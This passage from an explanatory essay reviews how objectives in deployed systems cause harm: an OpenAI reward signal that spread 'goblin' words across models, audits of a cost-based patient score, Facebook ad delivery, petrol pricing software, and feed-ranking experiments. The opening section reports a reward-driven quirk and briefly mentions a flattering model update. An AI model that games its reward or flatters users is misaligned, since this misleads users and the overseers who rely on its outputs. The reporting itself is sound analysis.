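Staff found that the word "goblin" clustered in answers to people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. These made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared roughly 78 times as often per answer as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal, which was meant to encourage playful language but unintentionally rewarded mentions of creatures too. When staff compared pairs of answers to the same problem, the signal tended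 to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, although training had applied the reward only when that personality was on. According to OpenAI, the reward made creature words more common in the model's output, staff reused some of that output as examples for later training, and the next model learned the words from those examples. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

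The evidence for the cause is fairly strong, because the comparison of paired answers points to one reward signal and the habit spread during training as expected if that signal were the cause. OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been a more direct test. Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to trace because staff could search for the word. Flattery is harder to trace because no single word identifies it, and an answer that praises a good plan may be honest.

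### How leaks and company accounts select the evidence

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took the Facebook documents with her and gave them to regulators and Congress to support her complaints about the company. News organisations worked from versions that her lawyers had redacted. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin (Gizmodo, 2022), includes 37 of the files, which experts had reviewed for anything dangerous to release. It omits two parts of the series on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. The published files show what staff proposed and objected to, but not everything the company knew about the metric.

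The files also contain arguments more often than decisions. In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee answered "Probably" and then argued that ranked feeds encourage shallow friendships. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. A headline about what "Facebook knew" can make one side of such an argument look like a finding the whole company had accepted. Much of the material comes from teams whose job was to look for harm, so it contains more about harm than memos from the rest of the company would.

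Companies select in the opposite direction. OpenAI published its account of the April update after the public had noticed the flattery and the company had reversed the update. Goodrow's history of YouTube's recommender, written for the company's blog, leaves out Zunger's rejected proposal. Neither company has an obvious reason to describe an objective that is still in use and profitable, or a warning it ignored without outsiders finding out.

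Staff did not write down everything they knew. A former YouTube executive told Bloomberg that lawyers had advised employees outside the moderation teams, verbally and never in writing, not to search for questionable videos, because the company's legal protection could weaken if it knew about them. Even a worried employee who followed this advice would have left no memo for a whistleblower to copy.

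## Outside audits: health care, job advertising and petrol prices

Outside researchers can measure what a component does to people, often without the developers' help, and so provide evidence that companies have little reason to publish. Audits of a health score, Facebook's job advertisements and German petrol prices all found an effect that the component's objective probably left out. The researchers knew the objective of the health score, but they knew only part of the objective in the Facebook audit and had to guess it in the petrol audit.

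### A patient score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so the organisers use scores from commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used scores. They had its inputs, predictions and target variable, and the patients' medical records, which is far more than most outside researchers get. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The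 hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Its target variable was the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. Insurers already record cost, and it is a rough measure of need because sicker people usually receive more care. But it understates the need of patients who receive less care than others with the same illness.

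Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of care a year for people who can easily see a doctor, and $2,000 for people who can't get time off work. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, people in the first group qualify with four illnesses and people in the second need five. This gap would remain even if the model predicted every patient's cost exactly.

In the hospital's records, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

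Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Average costs alone don't show this gap, because Black patients in the sample were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes such as poor transport, childcare demands, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. Their data don't separate these causes, but any of them would make cost a poor measure of need.

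To estimate how many places the gap in health affected, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would identify automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This benchmark would be hard to reach with a real score, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a real score has to predict them from the previous year's data.

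### Retraining the score on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target variable. One predicted total cost, one predicted "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each model on patients whose records they had not used in training, and looked at the 3% with the highest scores:

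| Target variable | Share of total cost among those selected | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This comparison is the study's best evidence that the choice of target caused the disparity, because the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The hospital would have lost little by switching, because care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the patients selected for chronic conditions accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those selected for total cost.

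Doctors had the final say on enrolment, so they could in principle have corrected the score. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rate as the doctors did, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test, a difference this large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.83. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

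The manufacturer was following its field when it chose to predict cost, like the data scientists who reused targets from published papers. One of the programme's aims was to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Carelessness by one company is therefore a less likely explanation, and competitors' products probably had the same fault.

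The study covers only one hospital and counts only diagnosed illnesses. People who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. To address the first limitation, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients together had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

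### Several plausible targets

Health has no single correct measure, so developers who replace cost must still choose what to use instead. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues studied how much that choice affects individual patients. They used a partly synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy.

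Their method combines the predictions for the same three targets into one score, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose Ann's predictions, on a common scale, are 2.0 for cost and 1.0 for illness, while Ben's are 1.0 and 2.5. If *w* is the weight on illness and the rest goes on cost, Ann scores 2 − *w* and Ben scores 1 + 1.5*w*. They tie at *w* = 0.4, so if there is only one place, Ann gets it when *w* is lower and Ben gets it when *w* is higher. Whoever misses out could reasonably ask why the hospital didn't choose a weight that favoured them.

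Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that nearly 5% of patients were selected under some weights and passed over under others. When they kept each target fixed and varied only the model, allowing any model almost as accurate as the best one, the outcome changed for about 1% to 2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because, by the paper's formulas, the first is a share of all patients and the second is a share of those selected. But since only a small minority of patients are selected, using the same denominator for both would make the choice of target look even more important.

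Some choices in that 5% are harder to defend than others, since the range of weights includes a score based on total cost alone. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found them to be 95% on chronic conditions and 5% on total cost. They describe a combined score as potentially the "best of both worlds", but this one is almost the same as predicting illness alone.

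The results also suggest that varying the weights can show whether a selection is arbitrary. When there was room for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected kept their places under every set of weights, so the hospital could defend selecting them without defending any particular weights. The other places depended on a judgement about what the programme was for. Some public agencies already make such judgements when they add predictions together. For example, a tool that prioritises homeless people for housing in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adds up the predicted chances that a person will need inpatient mental health care, enter jail or make at least four emergency visits within a year.

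### What changed after the health audit

Obermeyer and colleagues reported they were working unpaid with the manufacturer to put a better target into a future version. The 84% reduction came from a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how many patients gained a place in practice.

In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software, to investigate. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients' care. From May 2025, hospitals and insurers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

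Checking the cost score's inputs would not have revealed its racial bias, because race wasn't one of them. A hospital would still have had to review the score because it used age and sex, but the reviewer would have found the bias only by also asking what the score predicted and comparing the score with patients' health.

### Who sees a job advertisement

Employers who advertise on Facebook choose an audience, and Facebook decides which people in it see the advertisement. It holds an auction each time it has a space to fill. According to the company's documents, the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that people will respond, and the advertisement's predicted quality and relevance. An advertisement that Facebook expects a user to click can therefore beat one with a higher bid.

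Small differences in predicted response can produce large differences in who sees an advertisement. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and Facebook predicts that 1.6% of men and 1.4% of women will click. Showing the advertisement is then worth 1.6 cents for a man and 1.4 cents for a woman. If the best competing advertisement is always worth 1.5 cents, the employer wins every auction for men and none for women. Competing bids vary in practice, so the split is less extreme, but it can still arise without anyone telling the system to prefer men.

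Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by buying hundreds of advertisements for over $8,500. When they wanted to compare advertisements, they ran them at the same time with identical targeting. For most of the advertisements, they chose link clicks as the objective. Facebook reported how many men and women saw each advertisement but not the viewers' race, so the researchers had to infer it.

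To infer the race of people who saw an advertisement, the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They built an audience of 400,000 White voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington areas and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook reports where people see an advertisement, so a viewer's area indicated their race. A second audience reversed the areas, so the researchers could check whether a difference was due to race or geography. About 10% of viewers were outside the chosen areas, and the researchers could not infer their race.

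The job advertisements reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi company jobs. Among the housing advertisements, which also shared a budget, the Black share of the audience ranged from about 51% to over 72%.

Ali and colleagues considered two explanations other than Facebook's predictions. The first was price. If many advertisers want to reach women, an employer with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women. The researchers ran the same advertisement with daily budgets between $1 and $50, and the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. Price therefore matters, but it should shift the audience of all the job advertisements in the same direction, so it can't explain why advertisements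 for lumber jobs were shown mostly to men and those for cashier jobs mostly to women.

The other possibility was that viewers caused the skew, if men clicked more on some advertisements and Facebook then adjusted delivery. To test this, the researchers made images that stereotypically appeal to men or to women more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Facebook nevertheless delivered the advertisements to significantly different audiences. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

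The researchers could not tell whether those predictions were correct. Men may be more likely to click on lumber jobs, in which case Facebook was giving the advertiser cheaper clicks, as requested. An employer who wanted a wide range of applicants would still have reached few women. The audit covered only a small set of advertisements and doesn't show how skewed job advertising on Facebook was overall, or whether anyone missed a job because of the skew.

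### Meta's changes and an outside evaluation

American law prohibits discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit. By the time Ali and colleagues published their results, Facebook had agreed in a settlement to stop advertisers from targeting these advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. But the experiments had produced skewed audiences without such targeting. When the Department of Housing and Urban Development sued over discrimination in 2019, Facebook replied that it had "no evidence" that the delivery system was responsible.

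In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements, and this time the agreement covered delivery. Meta built a "variance reduction system", which compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advertisement with those of the people eligible to see it, then adjusts the bids to make the two groups more similar. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex, and for 81% by estimated race. It also said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements. The settlement was due to run until June 2026.

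The new system gives the delivery component a second objective, which is also a proxy. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Korolova and colleagues found that the system reduced the gap in their experiments with real advertisements. But it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers proposed an alternative method that reached more people from every group at a lower cost, which suggests that the extra cost was avoidable.

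They also criticised the settlement's measure of success, which counts how often Meta shows an advertisement rather than how many people see it. Showing the same advertisement to 100 women nine times each therefore counts as much as showing it once to 900. The settlement also allows Meta to close a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people. If 900 men and 100 women would have seen an advertisement for a flat, cutting the number of men to 100 balances the audience perfectly without helping any women. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports a similar problem in decision systems more generally, where some constraints meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

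### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Unlike the health score and Facebook's delivery system, which could each skew a selection on their own, pricing software may cause harm only when two competitors use it. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied this possibility in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, circulated in 2020 and later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They chose German petrol stations because the law requires stations to report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

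The database doesn't record which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in how stations set prices. Software can change prices more often and in smaller steps than a manager can, and it can respond to a rival within minutes. The researchers tested each station for sudden, lasting shifts in how many times a day it changed its prices, the average size of those changes, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They treated a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at around the same time.

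Comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading, because an owner might buy the software just when business was improving. The researchers also used adoption across each station's brand as an indirect measure. If a brand's head office encourages all its stations to adopt, that decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station. This method works only if the head office didn't make another change at the same time that also raised margins.

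The margin is the difference between the retail price and the station's wholesale cost. In the 2020 version of the paper, margins rose after adoption by about 9% on average at stations with a competitor in the same postal area, but did not rise at stations without one. Where an area had exactly two stations, the result depended on both:

| Stations using the software | Change in margins, compared with areas where neither did |
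|---|---|
| One of two | No significant change |
| Both | About 28% higher |

The pattern fits weaker competition better than the idea that the software just helped owners judge demand, which should have benefited stations without competitors too. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would make sense if it gradually learned that price cuts didn't raise profits.

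A rival's quick response can be enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose two stations each earn a margin of 10 cents a litre and sell 1,000 litres an hour, so each makes €100 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents, it sells 1,600 litres and makes €128 an hour until the other matches the cut. After that, each sells 1,000 litres an hour again and makes €80 an hour.

| Time the rival takes to match the cut | Profit over 20 hours from cutting | Profit over 20 hours from not cutting |
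|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | €2,080 | €2,000 |
| 1 hour | €1,648 | €2,000 |

A petrol station profits from cutting its price if its rival is slow to react, and drivers get cheaper petrol. If the rival reacts quickly, the cut loses money, so a pricing program designed only to maximise its own station's profit will learn to keep the price high. Two rival programs can both learn this without being instructed to cooperate. An engineer who examined only one of them might find nothing wrong, because the high price depends on how quickly the other reacts.

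This is one explanation that fits the data, but Assad and colleagues never saw the software or its objective. Profit is a reasonable guess, but a program that followed a simple rule, such as matching the cheapest rival and raising the price again at certain hours, could have produced a similar result. The researchers may also have misidentified some adopters, for instance where a new manager started changing prices more often. Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the estimated effect too small rather than create one. A more serious alternative explanation is that some other change, such as a new regional pricing policy, reached both stations in an area at about the same time.

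### Comparing the three audits

The three designs support conclusions of different strength about the objective:

| | Patient score | Job advertisements | Petrol prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers knew about the objective | The exact target variable | The goal they selected (clicks) and a general description of the auction | Nothing directly |
| Most informative comparison | The same data with different targets | The same audience with different advertisements | Areas where neither, one or both stations adopted |
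| Main remaining doubt | Whether recorded illness measures need equally well for everyone | Whether the predictions reflected real differences in interest | Whether something else changed when stations seemed to adopt |
| Measure by which the component could look successful | Accuracy in predicting cost | Clicks for the money spent | Profit at each station |

The study by Obermeyer and colleagues is the strongest evidence that an objective caused a particular harm, because only they could change the target and observe the result. Ali and colleagues could change the advertisement but not Facebook's model, so they established that delivery skewed the audience but had to infer from documents and the transparent images that predicted response was the reason. Assad and colleagues could not change anything, but they measured the harm itself, which was the higher margins that drivers paid for. The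 other two studies measured who got a place or saw an advertisement, not what happened to those people afterwards.

The usual tests of accuracy would not have revealed any of these problems. We know this about the health score because its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Facebook's click predictions could have matched actual clicks while women never saw the lumber jobs. A pricing program might forecast sales perfectly and still keep prices high. Developers would have had to measure something else, such as illness, who saw each ad, or prices across the whole area.

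The remedies differ because the people in charge wanted different things. The hospital wanted to help patients with complex needs, so a target that measures illness more closely serves its purpose better, and the manufacturer agreed to work on one. Korinek and Balwit would call this a failure of direct alignment. The petrol stations' owners probably got the extra profit they wanted, and drivers paid for it. That is a failure of social alignment, which calls for an outside remedy such as competition law. Facebook's case is partly both, since some employers want the cheapest clicks and others want a wide range of applicants.

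None of the audits can settle the scrutiny claim, because they don't record what the developers discussed before launch. But they show that the relevant checks were possible, at least for the manufacturer, which repeated the researchers' analysis on its own national data after the researchers told it what to look for.

Researchers have paid less attention to the choice of target than to other parts of the process. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, surveyed methods for making machine learning fairer and found that most concerned the statistical model, while few dealt with how developers define the problem. They also asked 37 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course to explain how a harmful system might have gone wrong. Many struggled to state exactly what the system predicted or to link a harm to a plausible cause.

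Black and colleagues also describe an audit that took too long. In 2020 the lending company Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of Upstart's lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the rates at which the model selected Black and White applicants. They then tried many combinations of inputs to find a less discriminatory model, and found one that performed somewhat worse but, in the law firm's view, acceptably. By the time they finished, Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues argue that a search covering every stage of development might have been quicker.

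## Field experiments with social media feeds

Ali and colleagues could change their advertisements but not the system that delivered them. Other researchers have changed the feed itself and then asked people how they felt about politics. Some worked with the platform, some paid users to choose a different setting, and some wrote browser extensions that rearranged posts. When researchers assign people to feeds at random, they can attribute later differences to the feeds rather than to differences between the people who prefer each one.

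Two feeds may affect people differently for reasons that have little to do with the feeds' objectives. Suppose someone's feed ranks posts by predicted engagement and includes some from strangers. She switches to a feed that shows only the accounts she follows, newest first, and becomes less angry about politics. This may be because of the new order or because she no longer sees strangers' posts. An experiment comes close to isolating the objective only if the same posts stay available and only their order changes. Even then, she will read different posts, since few people scroll far enough to see them all.

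### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed of the most recent tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

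On average, tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger than recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Participants said the political tweets chosen for engagement made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side.

Randomised tests at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. Yet the participants did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected. At least for political tweets, time spent was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted.

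In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, though it may also have favoured views the reader already held. The third list is closer to a test of a different objective than the chronological list is, because it drew on the two sets of tweets already collected, while the chronological list left out accounts the person didn't follow. But nobody used the third list as a daily feed, and people rated single tweets soon after reading them. Their ratings can't show whether people who read such tweets for months come to dislike their opponents more.

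### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they report that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

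Some of these changes in content may have cancelled each other out, since seeing fewer insults could make people warmer towards opponents and seeing dubious political stories more often could make them colder. But other experiments in the same project that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources did not change polarization either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on four of the project's papers, wrote that the results show the limits of trying to depolarize attitudes by changing feeds.

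The participants were already using the algorithmic feeds before the experiment began. If the feeds had changed their opinions in earlier years, a few weeks or months without the feeds might not change those opinions back.

### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching to an algorithmic feed and of switching away from one. X let users choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed, and "Following", a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 had used the chronological one.

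The design therefore contains two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who stayed with those who switched the algorithm on. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who stayed with those who switched it off:

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
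|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. All four differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two is. The comparison for switching off had about three times as many people, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its null results. Switching on moved an index combining all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching off moved it an insignificant 0.02 SD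 in the same direction, rather than back by a similar amount.

Neither affective polarization nor party loyalty changed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in opinions, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why the effect might persist

Some participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists were also more common in the algorithmic feed, but posts from news organisations were less common, at 11.3% compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed.

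People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. To see how much this mattered, Gauthier and colleagues compared participants' chronological feeds after the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment. Since a chronological feed follows the same rule for everyone, the difference must come mainly from whom people followed.

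X users who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. A music app can have the same lasting effect. If a listener subscribes to a band she discovered through a recommended playlist and later turns recommendations off, she will still hear the band because it is now on her own list.

This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes, since their participants had also built up lists of friends and pages while using an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a 2018 experiment that took people off Facebook did reduce political polarization. Leaving a platform removes the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm.

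No group in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have tested persistence directly. The evidence comes from two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand. People who started on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held up when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The table shows that people who had just switched the algorithm on ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along. This offers some support for persistence, but two different kinds of user could have ended up with similar opinions by coincidence.

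New follows probably don't explain the whole effect. Switching the algorithm on increased the share of people who followed any conservative account by 3.7 points. Even if all of those extra people had gone from sharing none of the Republicans' priorities to sharing all of them, the average would have risen by only 3.7 points, less than the 4.7 observed. But the two estimates are imprecise, and people who already followed conservatives may have followed more of them. Unless these explain the gap, some of the shift must have come from posts that the algorithm supplied directly. Those posts disappear when a user switches the algorithm off, so the change in opinion would have had to outlast them.

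### Whether X's objective caused the shift

The "For you" feed adds posts from strangers and reorders those from followed accounts, so the experiment tested X's whole system and doesn't show whether the engagement objective caused the conservative tilt. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which fits an engagement objective. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argued that the system promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time and place happened to be conservative.

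Gauthier and colleagues add that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Elon Musk had bought Twitter before the experiment, but an earlier study found that the ranking Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content. A deliberate change by Musk is therefore less likely to explain the whole tilt, though he may have increased it.

Quattrociocchi also regarded the results as complementing the Meta studies, not contradicting them. The other outside experts whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted praised the design too, but warned against applying the result to other countries. One of them, Celia Díaz Catalán, noted that X's algorithm changes constantly, so repeating the experiment might give a different result. X's current system, which has a new transformer, differs from the one participants used in 2023.

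### Moving hostile posts up and down

A more direct way to study polarization is to change the position of only the posts that might cause it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that did this on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

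The researchers ran two ten-day experiments, and 1,256 people completed one or the other. The feeds changed only in the last seven days. In one experiment, a browser extension pushed every hostile post far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's political side. The researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds. People in the control groups used the same extension but saw their feeds in the usual order.

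Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both results are statistically significant but imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. The survey after the experiment found no lasting change in these emotions.

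Only the experiment that moved posts down kept the same posts available. It resembles adding a large penalty for hostile posts to X's formula, so it is strong evidence about the effect of such a penalty. It is weaker evidence against the engagement objective, because it doesn't show how many of the hostile posts were in the feed as a result of that objective. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts received no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts as a whole received more than non-political ones. A formula that rewards engagement could therefore increase hostility by showing more political posts, even if it doesn't favour hostile ones over moderate ones.

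The researchers found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect would be small, but their data don't fully support that conclusion. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group. In a study of this size, that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the penalty reduced the reshare rate by more than a third, which a company would want to know before adopting it.

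### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of the browser-extension experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, they altered the feeds of people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. The sample was 9,386 people who had kept the extension for at least a week. Each person saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

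Two of the alternatives used software that scores posts for "bridging" qualities, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The table gives each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarization and on an index of users' experiences, such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting. A negative number in the last column means worse experiences.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) |
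|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by their bridging qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
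| Add News | Added posts from 95 news organisations | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

All five estimates show a reduction in polarization, which is some reason to believe the combined result. But only the first two rankings reordered the posts without changing which ones were available. Together they reduced polarization by 0.029 SD, which is not significant at the 5% level. The experiment therefore gives only tentative evidence that reordering alone reduces polarization, although one of the two reordering methods did well.

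The researchers also chose ten main outcomes in advance. If none had really changed, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 40%, assuming the outcomes were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The combined effect on polarization has a p-value of about 0.02, so it would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests, though the decline in user experience would.

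The two measures of feeling in the index partly explain the result. Participants rated their own party and the other one from 0 to 100, and the gap between the ratings shrank by about 1.5 points, which is just short of statistically significant on its own. People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, and someone who hopes to make politics friendlier might not welcome the cooling.

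Well-being did not change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Stray and colleagues suggest that the added news upset some people, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued. Piccardi and colleagues did not measure this kind of experience, so we don't know whether moving hostile posts down had similar drawbacks.

### Time spent on the platforms

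Stray and colleagues report that alternatives to the platforms' own rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. These changes were roughly 5 to 10% of the time participants spent on each site on a desktop. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not the best possible even for keeping people there.

The averages need checking, however, because the figures for all five rankings are nearly identical to those for the two reordering methods alone, although the other three rankings had quite different effects. On X, the five separate results range from a rise of 0.48 minutes to a fall of 0.51, and their simple average is a rise of only 0.13. The preprint does not explain the match. The separate results still support the claim that time on X can rise. It rose significantly under two of the rankings, but fell significantly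 under Diverse Approval.

Companies may also object that an average can obscure a change they care about. A platform could accept a small loss of viewing time but not the loss of its keenest users, who bring in much of the advertising revenue. The published averages don't show whether platforms lost those users.

### Comparing the results on polarization

The studies seem to conflict about whether feeds affect how people feel towards political opponents:

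| Study | What changed | Result for affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | The whole feed, from algorithmic to chronological | No detectable change |
| Milli and colleagues | Nothing in people's own feeds; they rated tweets from two lists | Worse feelings about opponents after tweets chosen for engagement |
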